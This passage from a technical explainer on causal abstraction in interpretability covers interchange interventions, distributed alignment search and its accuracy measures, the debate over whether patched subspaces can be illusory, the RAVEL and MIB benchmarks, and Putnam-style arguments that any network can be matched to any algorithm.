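If both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is y. If exactly one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither pair matches, the sum inside the ReLU is 0 − 1.98, so y is 0. The last two weights have to be negative because with +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "different".

With inputs of 0 and 1, |p − q| alone would give the right answers, but the larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* needs the two negative terms because Geiger and colleagues encode each shape there as two arbitrary numbers. The differences in the two numbers add up to 1.617 for the square and triangle, and 1.304 for the pentagon and triangle. If these are the two pairs, neither pair matches, so the answer should be "same", but |p − q| is 0.313 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.99 × (1.617 + 1.304) brings the result below zero, and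 the network correctly answers "same".

To match the small network to the algorithm, we assign each input to its own variable, u₁ and u₂ to B₁, u₃ and u₄ to B₂, and y to C. We leave the second hidden layer unassigned. The map for B₁ gives 1 if u₁ and u₂ are equal and 0 if they aren't, and the map for B₂ does the same with u₃ and u₄. The map for C gives 1 if y is 0.

Without any intervention, the base (1, 1, 1, 0) gives a first hidden layer of (0, 0, 1, 0), a second of (0, 1, 0, 1) and an output of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "different". The maps give B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0, as in the algorithm.

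Now patch the units for B₂ from the source (1, 1, 1, 1). In the source run, u₃ and u₄ are both 0. Copying them into the base run changes u₃ from 1 to 0, every unit in the second hidden layer becomes 0, and so does the output. The network now answers "same", and so does the algorithm when we set B₂ to 1. Here are this patch and three others:

| Base | Source | (u₃, u₄) before and after | y before and after | C before and after |
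|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) → (0, 0) | 0.01 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) → (0, 0) | 0 → 0.01 | 1 → 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0) → (1, 0) | 0 → 0.01 | 1 → 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) → (0, 1) | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0 → 0 |

The patches from (1, 1, 1, 1) make the same change to u₃ and u₄ but have opposite effects on the output, because the first two inputs match in one base and not in the other. So the two units can't simply be storing the answer to the whole task. The patch from (1, 1, 0, 1) reverses which of the last two inputs is larger, and the output stays the same.

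The map for B₂ fails for some values that an experimenter could insert. Suppose she sets both u₃ and u₄ to 5, which no input of 0s and 1s produces. The units are equal, so the map gives B₂ = 1. But q is now 10, and if the first pair matches, y is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so the network outputs "different" where the algorithm outputs "same". *Causal Abstraction* avoids this by leaving the maps for intermediate variables undefined on values that no input produces, so only patches count as interventions on these variables. This also avoids some of the trouble with ablations, which can create activations unlike any the network normally computes, but a perfect match then implies nothing about what the network does with such activations.

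With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. Geiger and colleagues report that their larger network matches the algorithm on all of them. They also prove that three operations are enough to specify any such grouping. In the small network, the three operations are ignoring the second hidden layer, merging u₃ and u₄ into one variable, and merging that variable's values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value, "different".

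### Measuring an imperfect match

A constructive abstraction either holds or it doesn't, and trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Researchers therefore usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = E_i[1{out(τ(Run(L_i))) = out(Run(H_ω(i)))}]

The function *out* picks the output from the list of values, 1{…} is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and E_i is the average over patches i drawn from a chosen distribution. If base and source are always the same input, patching changes nothing, and IIA is how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

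The three-digit adder shows how far IIA can fall below ordinary accuracy. Suppose we match the algorithm's intermediate sum to the unused unit that holds i + j, then patch it with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, but the network still gives 6. The two agree only if the first two digits have the same sum in both inputs. If all digits are equally likely, this happens 6.7% of the time, so IIA is 6.7% even though the network's accuracy is 100%.

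Matching the intermediate sum to the unit that adds all three digits hardly helps. Patching that unit makes the network output 15, the sum of the source's digits. This output matches the algorithm's only when the third digit is the same in both inputs, so the IIA is 10%.

A high score can also be weak evidence, because patching units that have no effect on the network's output can still match the algorithm's output. In the equality task with inputs of 0 and 1, a random source leaves B₂, and so the algorithm's output, unchanged half the time. If the network solves the task, patching such units would therefore give an IIA of 50%. We have to compare a score with this baseline, or count only the patches that should change the output.

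Geiger and colleagues used a stricter measure in their 2021 study of BERT, which tested whether the model computed the relation between smaller phrases as a step towards judging two whole sentences. They took 1,000 examples that the model judged correctly and patched between every pair in both directions, making a million patches for each location. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every patch between members gave the output that the algorithm predicted, and in which the algorithm predicted that at least one patch would change the output.

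For almost all of the phrases, they found such sets in BERT, covering a significant share of the examples. The sets were much smaller in a BiLSTM, an older kind of network. BERT was 88% accurate on the task and the BiLSTM only 46%, which fits the idea that BERT does well because it follows something like the algorithm. But they chose each set by looking at which patches succeeded, so the result can't be used to predict which new examples BERT would handle this way. And requiring only one patch to change the output does little to rule out sets that match for trivial reasons.

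IIA averages over patches, so it can hide rare but severe failures. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead scores a match by its largest error over all low-level interventions. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat both measures as cases of a general scheme in which the researcher chooses how to compare outcomes, how often each intervention occurs, and how to combine the results into a single number. They add that for safety we may need a perfectly faithful match on some kinds of input, while it matters less on others.

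### Changing the coordinates

The hand-built network uses separate units for each variable. Trained networks usually spread several variables over the same units, so there may be no way to group the units to match the algorithm's variables.

*Causal Abstraction* has a very small example. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

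y₁ = 0.940x₁ + 0.342x₂

y₂ = −0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂

The output function undoes the rotation and checks whether x₁ + x₂ = 2. Suppose the base is (1, 0) and we want to change the stored value of x₂ to 1, using (0, 1) as the source. The hidden units are (0.940, −0.342) in the base run and (0.342, 0.940) in the source run. Patching only y₂ gives (0.940, 0.940). Undoing the rotation gives about 0.56 for x₁ and 1.20 for x₂, so the output stays at 0 when it should be 1. Patching only y₁ also fails, and patching both units replaces x₁ as well.

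To change x₂ alone, we undo the rotation before patching. The base activations become (1, 0), patching the second coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives (1.282, 0.598). Both units have changed, but x₁ has kept its value, and the output is now 1, as it should be.

A translation is a re-description of this kind. It uses an alignment map, an invertible function from the old variables to new ones, so no information is lost. A translated network is therefore the same causal system in different coordinates, whereas a constructive abstraction leaves out details. Changing one new variable can require a complicated edit to the original units, but Geiger and colleagues prove that these edits combine in the same way as ordinary interventions. Edits to two different variables have the same effect in either order, and a second edit to the same variable overrides the first.

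An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network. Geiger, Harding and colleagues propose that this is what it means for a system to implement an algorithm, relative to the class of alignment maps we allow. They report that in a network trained on the hierarchical equality task, researchers found no set of units that matched either intermediate variable, but could match both by rotating a hidden layer.

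### Content from causal role

If a network implements the equality algorithm, what do its hidden units represent? Geiger, Harding and Icard begin with the algorithm. Suppose that A₃ and A₄ represent two faces. In any run without interventions, B₂ is 1 exactly when the faces have the same expression, so it meets the Information criterion. C depends on B₂, and the answer is right only because B₂ is, which meets the Use criterion. Finally, if both faces are smiling and we set B₂ to 0, it has the wrong value for that input and the answer is wrong, provided that B₁ is right. (If B₁ were wrong too, the two errors would cancel.)

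The error in the last step is induced, since B₂ is never wrong without an intervention. A network that made this error without one would match the algorithm only imperfectly.

The algorithm makes Harding's test of use more precise, because it predicts a specific output for every pair of base and source inputs, including those where the output shouldn't change. Patching also makes ablation unnecessary.

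The meaning of B₂ comes from its position in the algorithm. On a common view in philosophy, an internal state gets at least part of its content from its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. If the inputs and outputs already have content, then a variable represents whether two faces match if it depends on whether they match and contributes to the answer for that reason. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a network's units can inherit this content. In the hand-built network, the pair u₃ and u₄ has the same causal role as B₂, so the pair represents whether the two faces have the same expression.

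On this view, units can carry information that isn't part of what they represent. A probe could decode from u₃ and u₄ which of two different faces is smiling, since the units hold (1, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other. But the rest of the network uses only their sum, so the content they inherit is that the faces differ. Geiger and colleagues made a similar point in 2021 about networks that add three numbers. If a location matches the intermediate sum x + y, its activations may correlate with z, but the network doesn't use the location for information about z.

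The account assumes that the inputs and outputs have content without explaining how they get it. If the last two inputs stood for the directions of two arrows, the same units would represent whether the arrows point the same way.

A change of coordinates makes it harder to say what carries the content. In the hand-built network, the vehicle for B₂ is a pair of units, but in the rotated network, no unit or group of units holds x₂ without also holding x₁. Instead, the set of points where 0.342y₁ + 0.940y₂ = 1 stands for "x₂ = 1". These points form a diagonal line in the plane of possible activations. This fits Shea's suggestion that a vehicle is a set of points in activation space.

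With other alignment maps, even a set of points may not be enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for the equality task, in which a variable D₁ compares the first pair, like B₁, and a variable D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output C copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it, much like the unused sum in the three-digit adder. Yet an alignment map can turn this circuit into the original algorithm by keeping D₁ as B₁ and defining B₂ as same(D₁, D₂). This works because D₂ equals same(B₁, B₂), and comparing that with B₁ gives back B₂.

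Suppose we want to set B₁ to 0 in this circuit. Setting D₁ to 0 doesn't change the output, so we also have to change how the circuit computes D₂, making it ignore the first pair and give 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ. This replaces part of the computation instead of inserting a value. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the vehicle for "the two shapes are the same" can't simply be a set of points here, and has to be understood in terms of the operation that puts the circuit into the corresponding state. They accept that this circuit implements the algorithm in their minimal sense, but acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't, and that we might not want to explain its success by saying it represents whether the faces match. To rule out such cases, we would have to limit which alignment maps count.

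## Searching for the subspace that holds a variable

The search is usually limited to rotations. A rotation gives activation space new axes without stretching or bending it, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes. There are still infinitely many rotations to choose from. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a good rotation by training it.

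### Why single neurons aren't enough

Earlier studies looked for groups of neurons that matched each variable. Even a layer with 16 neurons has over 65,000 possible groups, and BERT's layers have 768 neurons, so researchers could only try a small selection.

A complete search might fail too, because trained networks often spread several variables over the same neurons. A later layer can read a variable from a direction that combines several neurons as easily as from a single neuron, so ordinary training does little to confine each variable to its own neurons.

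### How the search works

DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm and then looks for the place where the network carries it out, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". For a single variable, the steps are:

1. The researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model and picks a variable, such as B₁ in the equality task. She also picks a layer and the number of coordinates, k, that the variable may occupy.
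2. She runs the network on a base b and a source s, and multiplies both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. She replaces the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back, and lets the remaining layers run.
4. She makes the matching swap in the algorithm and notes its output, y*.
5. She adjusts R by gradient descent so that the network gives y* a higher probability, and repeats this over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
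6. She measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that she didn't use in training.

Let m be a list with 1 for each coordinate to swap and 0 for the others, and let ∘ multiply two lists entry by entry. The patched vector is

h* = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rh(b) + m ∘ Rh(s)]

where Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The training objective is to minimise

L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | b, h*)

which adds up, over all pairs, the cross-entropy between the algorithm's output and the patched network's. To look for two variables at once, the researcher uses two sources and gives each variable its own coordinates.

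### A search in two dimensions

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a close variant of the network that rotates its two inputs by 20° and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Here the hidden units are

h₁ = 0.940x₁ − 0.342x₂

h₂ = 0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂

and it outputs "true" if the score h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. The algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, then checks that both are 1. To find the first variable, we look for a direction v = (cos θ, sin θ) along which to patch:

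h* = h(b) + [v · h(s) − v · h(b)]v

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm gets x₁ = 1 from the source, keeps x₂ = 1 from the base, and outputs "true". The hidden units are (−0.342, 0.940) in the base run and (0.598, 1.282) in the source run. Patching h₁ alone (θ = 0°) gives (0.598, 0.940) and a score of −0.26, so the network wrongly outputs "false". At θ = 20°, the patched vector is (0.598, 1.282) and the score is 0.08.

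The table adds a second pair for which the score should also be positive, and counts how many of the 16 possible pairs come out right:

| Angle θ | Base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Base (1, 1), source (1, 0) | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.42 | 15 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 | 15 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 | 16 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.16 | 14 |
| 45° | 0.08 | −0.52 | 12 |

At 45°, v is the direction the output is computed from, so the patch copies the source's whole answer instead of just x₁. That still gets 12 of the 16 pairs right, because the source's answer often matches the algorithm's prediction. Every angle from about 14° to 23° gets all 16 right, so a perfect IIA doesn't identify a unique direction.

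### Trained equality networks

Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the hierarchical equality task, representing each object by a random vector. The networks solved the task perfectly. The researchers then used DAS to search each layer for the variables of three algorithms: one that compares both pairs of objects and then compares the results, one that stores only the first comparison, and one that stores only the identity of the first object. The IIAs below are for a network with 16 units per layer, using the largest subspaces they tried. Chance is about 0.50.

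| Variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Neuron search, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| First comparison only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The two comparisons were therefore present in the first layer, but not in any group of neurons that the search tried, which included only sets of neighbouring neurons. The neurons closest to the learned rotation did somewhat better, at 0.73, but still far worse than the rotation itself. The second row is consistent with the first, because an algorithm that stores one comparison is a coarser description of an algorithm that stores both.

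A subspace could pass this test by storing the identities of the two objects and leaving the comparison to a later layer. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the first comparison to look for the first object's identity. IIA stayed at chance, so the network seems to store in this subspace whether the objects match rather than which objects they are.

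BERT gave the opposite result. The researchers trained it to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS matched a subspace of its ninth layer perfectly to a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But with a second rotation, they found the identity of the first word inside that subspace, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The apparent representation of entailment was, in their phrase, a "data structure" holding two words. A perfect IIA for a variable therefore does not always show that the network has already computed it at that point.

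These IIAs come from the same pairs that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three runs, so some of the fit may be specific to those pairs. The search is also more likely to find something by accident in a large layer. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance, it found nothing in small networks, but IIA rose as they made the hidden layers orders of magnitude larger than the input.

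### Price tagging in Alpaca

Language models have layers with thousands of units, so in *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both worries on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price and a range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and asked it to answer "yes" if the price fell within the range and "no" if it didn't. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

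The rotation matrix for one of Alpaca's layers has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million numbers to train, so running DAS again for every possible k would be far too slow. Boundless DAS learns k as well. During training, the entries of m can take values between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can move the boundary of the subspace. The entries are then rounded to 0 or 1 for testing. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

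They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds as one unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

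The first two algorithms score as high as Alpaca's own accuracy or higher. IIA can exceed that accuracy because a patch sometimes moves the network to a state from which it answers correctly. Each score is the highest over many layers and positions, which favours all four algorithms. Still, the gap between the first two and the other two is large, and the first two score high only at certain layers and positions, while the other two score moderately almost everywhere.

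The transfer tests are stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then used it unchanged with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. IIA was 0.94 with the original bounds and 0.95 with the new ones. For the two-bound algorithm, IIA was 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". A subspace that stored particular prices, or the words of the answer, would be unlikely to pass both kinds of test.

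With an untrained network of the same size, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. It could also find directions that made the network output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But these accidental successes fell to 0 in every transfer test. IIA on the training task can therefore be misleading in a large network, and testing transfer to new inputs catches at least this kind of error.

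### A patch that opens an unused route

Some false positives survive testing on new inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the network never uses that subspace for the variable. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units, and its output is a weighted sum:

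h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit holds x, but the output does not depend on it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second unit could change the output but is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, so that the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching h₂ alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Now patch along the diagonal between these two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source exceeds the base by 4/√2 in this direction. Adding 4/√2 times v to the base vector gives

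h* = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, as if x had changed from 1 to 5. This works for any two numbers, so testing new pairs would not expose the problem. The first unit carries the information about x, the second affects the output, and the patch connects them. The coordinates along v and across it each have values that occur on real inputs, but no input produces the combination (3, 2, 1). Patching a subspace can therefore move activations outside their normal range even though it copies only values that occur.

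The proposed check is to split v into the part that later computation ignores and the remainder, then patch along the remainder alone. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the ignored part.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that names Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. In the seventh and eighth layers, attention heads, which move information between words, detect whether the repeated name came first or second. They add this information to the residual stream, the running sum to which every part of a layer adds its output. Heads in later layers read it and copy the other name. The eighth layer also contains an MLP, a block that processes each position separately, but it seemed to contribute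 little.

They used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in the MLP's activations and one in the residual stream after the same layer. All tests used new names, objects and sentence templates. The middle column below shows what percentage of the network's preference for the right name a patch removed on average. A value above 100% means that the network on average prefers the wrong name, as it should after these patches.

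| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, "ignored" means ignored by the three heads that mainly copy the name, since every direction there affects some later computation. Removing the ignored part barely changes the effect of the residual-stream direction, but it eliminates most of the effect of the MLP direction. Patching the whole MLP doesn't help at all.

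MLPs have many dimensions in which this can happen. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream.

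They also tested GPT-2 XL on facts, patching from "The Colosseum is in" to "The Eiffel Tower is in" to make the model answer "Rome". DAS found directions in the MLPs that did this, but the effect again disappeared when they removed the ignored part. They connect this to fact editing, which changes a model's weights to overwrite a fact. A dormant route would explain why such edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

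### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first object that the MLP result is too weak to be an illusion. Only 4.2% of the patches switched the answer, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the cases, and they would interpret such a low IIA as a failure to find the variable.

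The two measures give different results because GPT-2 usually gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction on the logarithmic scale that one measure uses lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1, so the answer doesn't change. The reply points out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% on this scale. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that networks often combine small contributions from several parts, so three such directions together could switch the answer.

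The objection is therefore a good defense for anyone who reports only high IIAs. But the copying network has a perfect IIA along the illusory direction, so requiring a high IIA can't fully solve the problem.

The second objection is that the facts experiment trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. For one pair, an algorithm that always returns the source's answer fits as well as one that looks up a location. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the match uninformative and expect the directions to fail on other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names.

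Their third objection is that the check can reject a direction the network uses. In the copying network, the third unit carries x, so its direction is (0, 0, 1). Changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, and removing that component from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching x = 5 into x = 1 with this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check wrongly labels (0, 0, 1) an illusion.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its original length. A patch along a line normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes it give 5 again. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would widen the gap, but in this network rescaling closes it.) The illusory direction then also gives 5, because the output depends on only one direction and every rescaled remainder is that direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and looks better than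 the real one. So in the copying network, the check doesn't identify the real direction with or without rescaling.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction take the role of the third unit. They think real networks differ because attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream have different functions, and a similar rotation would have to mix them.

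Wu and colleagues regard the supposed illusions as facts about how a network arranges its activations. They argue that a network may hold two copies of a variable whose effects normally cancel, and that a patch that changes one copy reveals real structure. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but find it unlikely that so many MLPs would contain such exact cancellations. Their result with random weights supports their doubt, since training can't have put a useful copy there. Researchers still disagree about whether a subspace can hold a variable when the part of the network containing it does nothing as a whole.

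The two groups agree on the residual stream. In their own experiment with names, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of about 70% there and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. Makelov and colleagues advise searching in bottlenecks like the residual stream, which an earlier part of the network can't bypass, and tracing which parts write and read the direction.

### Changing one attribute and sparing the others

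A subspace can also be too large. If it holds everything about a city, patching it will change the continent as predicted, but it will also change the language and the time zone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure these side effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes.

Suppose a method proposes a subspace for "continent". The experimenter patches the activations in that subspace from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of", and the model should answer "Asia". She then makes the same patch in "People in Paris speak", and the model should still answer "French". The Cause score is the share of patches that change the target attribute correctly, the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, and the final score is their average. The Iso score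 measures something close to Harding's control condition, but uses the model's answers instead of probes.

DAS trains only for the first goal. Huang and colleagues therefore added the second to its objective, so that a rotation also loses points when a patch changes another attribute. On Llama2-7B, the final scores were:

| Method | New entities | New sentence templates |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
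| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS with both goals | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to describe activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. On questions the model answers correctly, a patch that changed nothing would have a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 100%, so it would score about 50% overall. The sparse autoencoder did no better than that, and even the best method is far from separating the attributes.

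Part of the difficulty may come from the model. Country and language were hard to separate with every supervised method, as were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. Separation improved with depth; for "country", the Iso score of the best method rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), extended the comparison to four tasks and five models. In one track, researchers submit the parts of a network that matter most in a task. In the other, they submit a location in the network and a way to re-describe its activations so that one feature matches a given causal variable, and the entry is scored by intervening on that feature. DAS did best on the second track, and the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage because it is trained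 on the kind of intervention that the benchmark scores, while sparse autoencoders are trained without reference to the variable being sought.

The benchmark has since become a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions in training substantially improved results on the second track. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS that replaces the rotation with any learnable invertible function and adds a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Better scores from more flexible functions are hard to interpret, because flexibility also makes it easier to match an algorithm that the network doesn't follow.

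### From a high score to the three criteria

A high IIA on new pairs supports Information, because the patched output can follow the source's value only if the swapped coordinates vary with that value. The illusory direction also meets the Information criterion, since it includes a unit that holds x.

The same IIA score supports Use if the patch acts through a route the network normally takes and leaves other properties unchanged. IIA alone establishes neither condition. The residual-stream result for GPT-2, where we know what writes the variable and what reads it, is therefore better evidence of Use than an equally high score in an unexamined layer would be. The Iso score helps show whether the patch leaves other properties unchanged, at least those on the benchmark's list.

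These experiments almost never test for misrepresentation. RAVEL mostly keeps the questions that a model answers correctly, and a patch from Tokyo into Paris inserts a false value instead of detecting one that was already there. Wu and colleagues came closest to a test when they evaluated the two-bound algorithm on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong. IIA was 0.71, and the places with high scores were largely the same as before. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. That could mean that one of the two variables had a false value, or that both were right and a later step failed.

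A different choice of source input could separate these explanations. Suppose Alpaca says "yes" to 9.50 dollars when the upper bound is 8.55. The researcher would patch in only the upper-bound variable from an input where the price is also too high and Alpaca correctly says "no". If this changes the answer to "no", but patching the same variable from other inputs that Alpaca gets wrong does not, the variable's original value was probably false.

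## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

If we can pair the states of a physical system with the states of a computation however we like, almost any object seems to carry out almost any computation. Philosophers noticed this problem decades ago, and flexible alignment maps raise a less extreme form of it.

### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made this argument against a simple account of computation, in which a system implements a program if some mapping turns the system's sequence of states into the program's. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun passes through six slightly different physical states in six seconds. If we count the first, third and fifth as A and the others as B, then by this account the rock has run the machine's program for six steps. If we counted them differently, it would have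 run another program.

David Chalmers answered with a stricter account of implementation, which Geiger and colleagues discuss in their paper on computational explanation. He described computations whose states have several components. To implement such a computation, a system must divide into parts that correspond to the components and affect one another as the program specifies. The rock fails this test because we labelled its states as wholes after the fact, and we can't use those labels to work out what would have happened if one component had been different.

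Causal abstraction makes the same kind of demand, since it gives each variable its own part of the system and checks what happens when an experimenter changes that part. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it is still vulnerable to Putnam's argument if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They don't mention the older debate, but Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument.

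### What the theorem assumes

Take a network that solves a task, and any algorithm that solves the same task. According to the theorem, some alignment map makes the two agree perfectly on every patch, provided that:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
- No layer merges two different inputs into the same activation vector.
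- In every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some activation vector from which the rest of the network gives that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Language models come close to meeting most of these assumptions. Texts and digital images are countable. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights keeps all its inputs distinct with probability 1. The second assumption is less safe for other networks, because a ReLU can erase the difference between two negative numbers. The third can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow to make every word in its vocabulary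 the top prediction, although this seems to be rare in practice.

### How the proof works

A small example illustrates the main idea. The equality task with four binary values has 16 possible inputs. We can read each one as a binary number, so that (1, 1, 1, 0) is 14 and (1, 1, 1, 1) is 15. Suppose a network solves the task and has a hidden layer of two units whose activation vector is different for each input. We can then define an alignment map that gives the vector for input n the new coordinates (n, n).

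Let the first coordinate stand for B₂, the variable for whether the last two inputs match. We can work out B₂ from the last two binary digits of n. The second coordinate is the spare one, and it also identifies the whole input.

Patching B₂ from source 15 into base 14 gives the coordinates (15, 14). No input produces this pair, so we can still choose which activation vector it corresponds to. The first coordinate gives B₂ = 1, and we know from the second that the first two inputs match, so the algorithm would output "same". We therefore let (15, 14) correspond to an unused activation vector from which the network outputs "same". Once we do this for all 240 ordered pairs of different numbers, the network and the algorithm agree on every patch.

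The third assumption guarantees that a suitable vector exists. Small changes to that vector don't change the answer, so the vectors close to it are also suitable. There are enough of them to give each combination its own vector, which keeps the map invertible.

The full proof does the same thing layer by layer. With infinitely many inputs, it uses real numbers as labels. There are enough of them because the real numbers are uncountable and only countably many activation vectors can arise from inputs and patches. Every coordinate again identifies the whole vector, so any coordinate can stand for any variable.

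In the example, the alignment map computes the algorithm's answer, because we built the map by calculating that answer for each patch and then picking a vector that made the network give it. The network only had to have different activations for different inputs and be able to give both answers. The same problem arises when a powerful probe learns an arbitrary labelling from activations that preserve the whole input.

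Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting. It shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample of patches, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The theorem also covers only patches, so it doesn't guarantee that the network and the algorithm still agree if an experimenter inserts values that no input or patch produces. It doesn't apply to linear maps, which can't send each combination wherever we like.

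### Maps that fit untrained networks

To see how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiments from the original study of distributed alignment search (DAS). Their networks had three hidden layers of 16 units and solved the task with over 99% accuracy. They compared three kinds of alignment map. The first kept the neurons as they were and searched for the best groups, and the second was a rotation, as in DAS. The third was a RevNet, a non-linear neural network built to be invertible, so that its input can always be recovered from its output. They trained the maps on 1.28 million patches and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on 10,000 new ones.

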